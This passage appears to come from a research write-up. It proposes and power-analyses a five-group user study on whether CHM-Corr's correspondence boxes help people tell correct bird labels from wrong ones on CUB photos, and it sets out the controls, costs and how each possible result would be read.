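These figures are for accuracy, and discernment needs a separate calculation. With 60 users judging 30 photos each, the standard error for a difference in d′ is about 0.10, even if all answers are independent. A study of that size would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2. An 80% chance requires about 120 users per group, or 180 if the variance is 50% higher because the same users and photos recur across answers (own arithmetic).

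### A study of whether boxes improve discernment

The following design would test whether correspondences help people tell right bird labels from wrong ones. It uses 600 CUB test photos with CHM-Corr's labels, half of them wrong. Participants first pass a short bird-matching test without AI, and the researchers then randomly assign them to five groups of 180.

| Group | What users see with the photo | What it adds to the study |
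|---|---|---|
| No AI | "Is this a Western Gull?", with no mention of an AI | How well people check a name unaided |
| Label only | The AI's label and confidence score | Baseline for all explanations |
| Examples | The same, plus five training photos | Effect of examples |
| Real boxes | The same, plus CHM-Corr's boxes | Effect of correspondences |
| Random boxes | The same, but with boxes on randomly chosen patches | Whether any boxes would do |

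The three groups with examples need the same layout, including a copy of the input above each example, so that the boxes are the only difference. Random boxes are a control, like the salient-object map in the 2021 study. Because users would believe that the AI had compared the patches in the random boxes, the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

In each group, a randomly chosen half of the users would see six reference photos of the named species before each trial. This would require no extra participants, and it would test the most likely explanation for the low scores in the *PCNN* study.

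Each of the 900 users judges 30 photos in one step, which gives 27,000 judgements in total and nine per photo in each group. Paying each user for half an hour at the 2022 study's rate of $13.50 an hour would cost about $6,100. To see how behaviour changes when errors are rarer, another 60 users shown examples and 60 shown real boxes could each judge 90 photos, of which only 15 have wrong labels.

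The researchers would name the difference in d′ between the group shown real boxes and the group shown plain examples as the main result in advance. They would also report both rejection rates, the criterion, and accuracy reweighted to CHM-Corr's ordinary error rate. With 180 users per group, the interval for the difference in d′ would extend about 0.14 on either side of the estimate. An estimate near zero would therefore rule out a gain of 0.2, which the 2022 data could not do.

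If real boxes raise d′ and random boxes don't, the matches themselves help people tell which labels are wrong. If both raise it equally, the benefit probably comes from looking more closely at the photos, and an instruction to compare the parts might work as well. If neither raises it but both make people reject more labels, the boxes are acting as a warning, and a designer could use a written warning instead.
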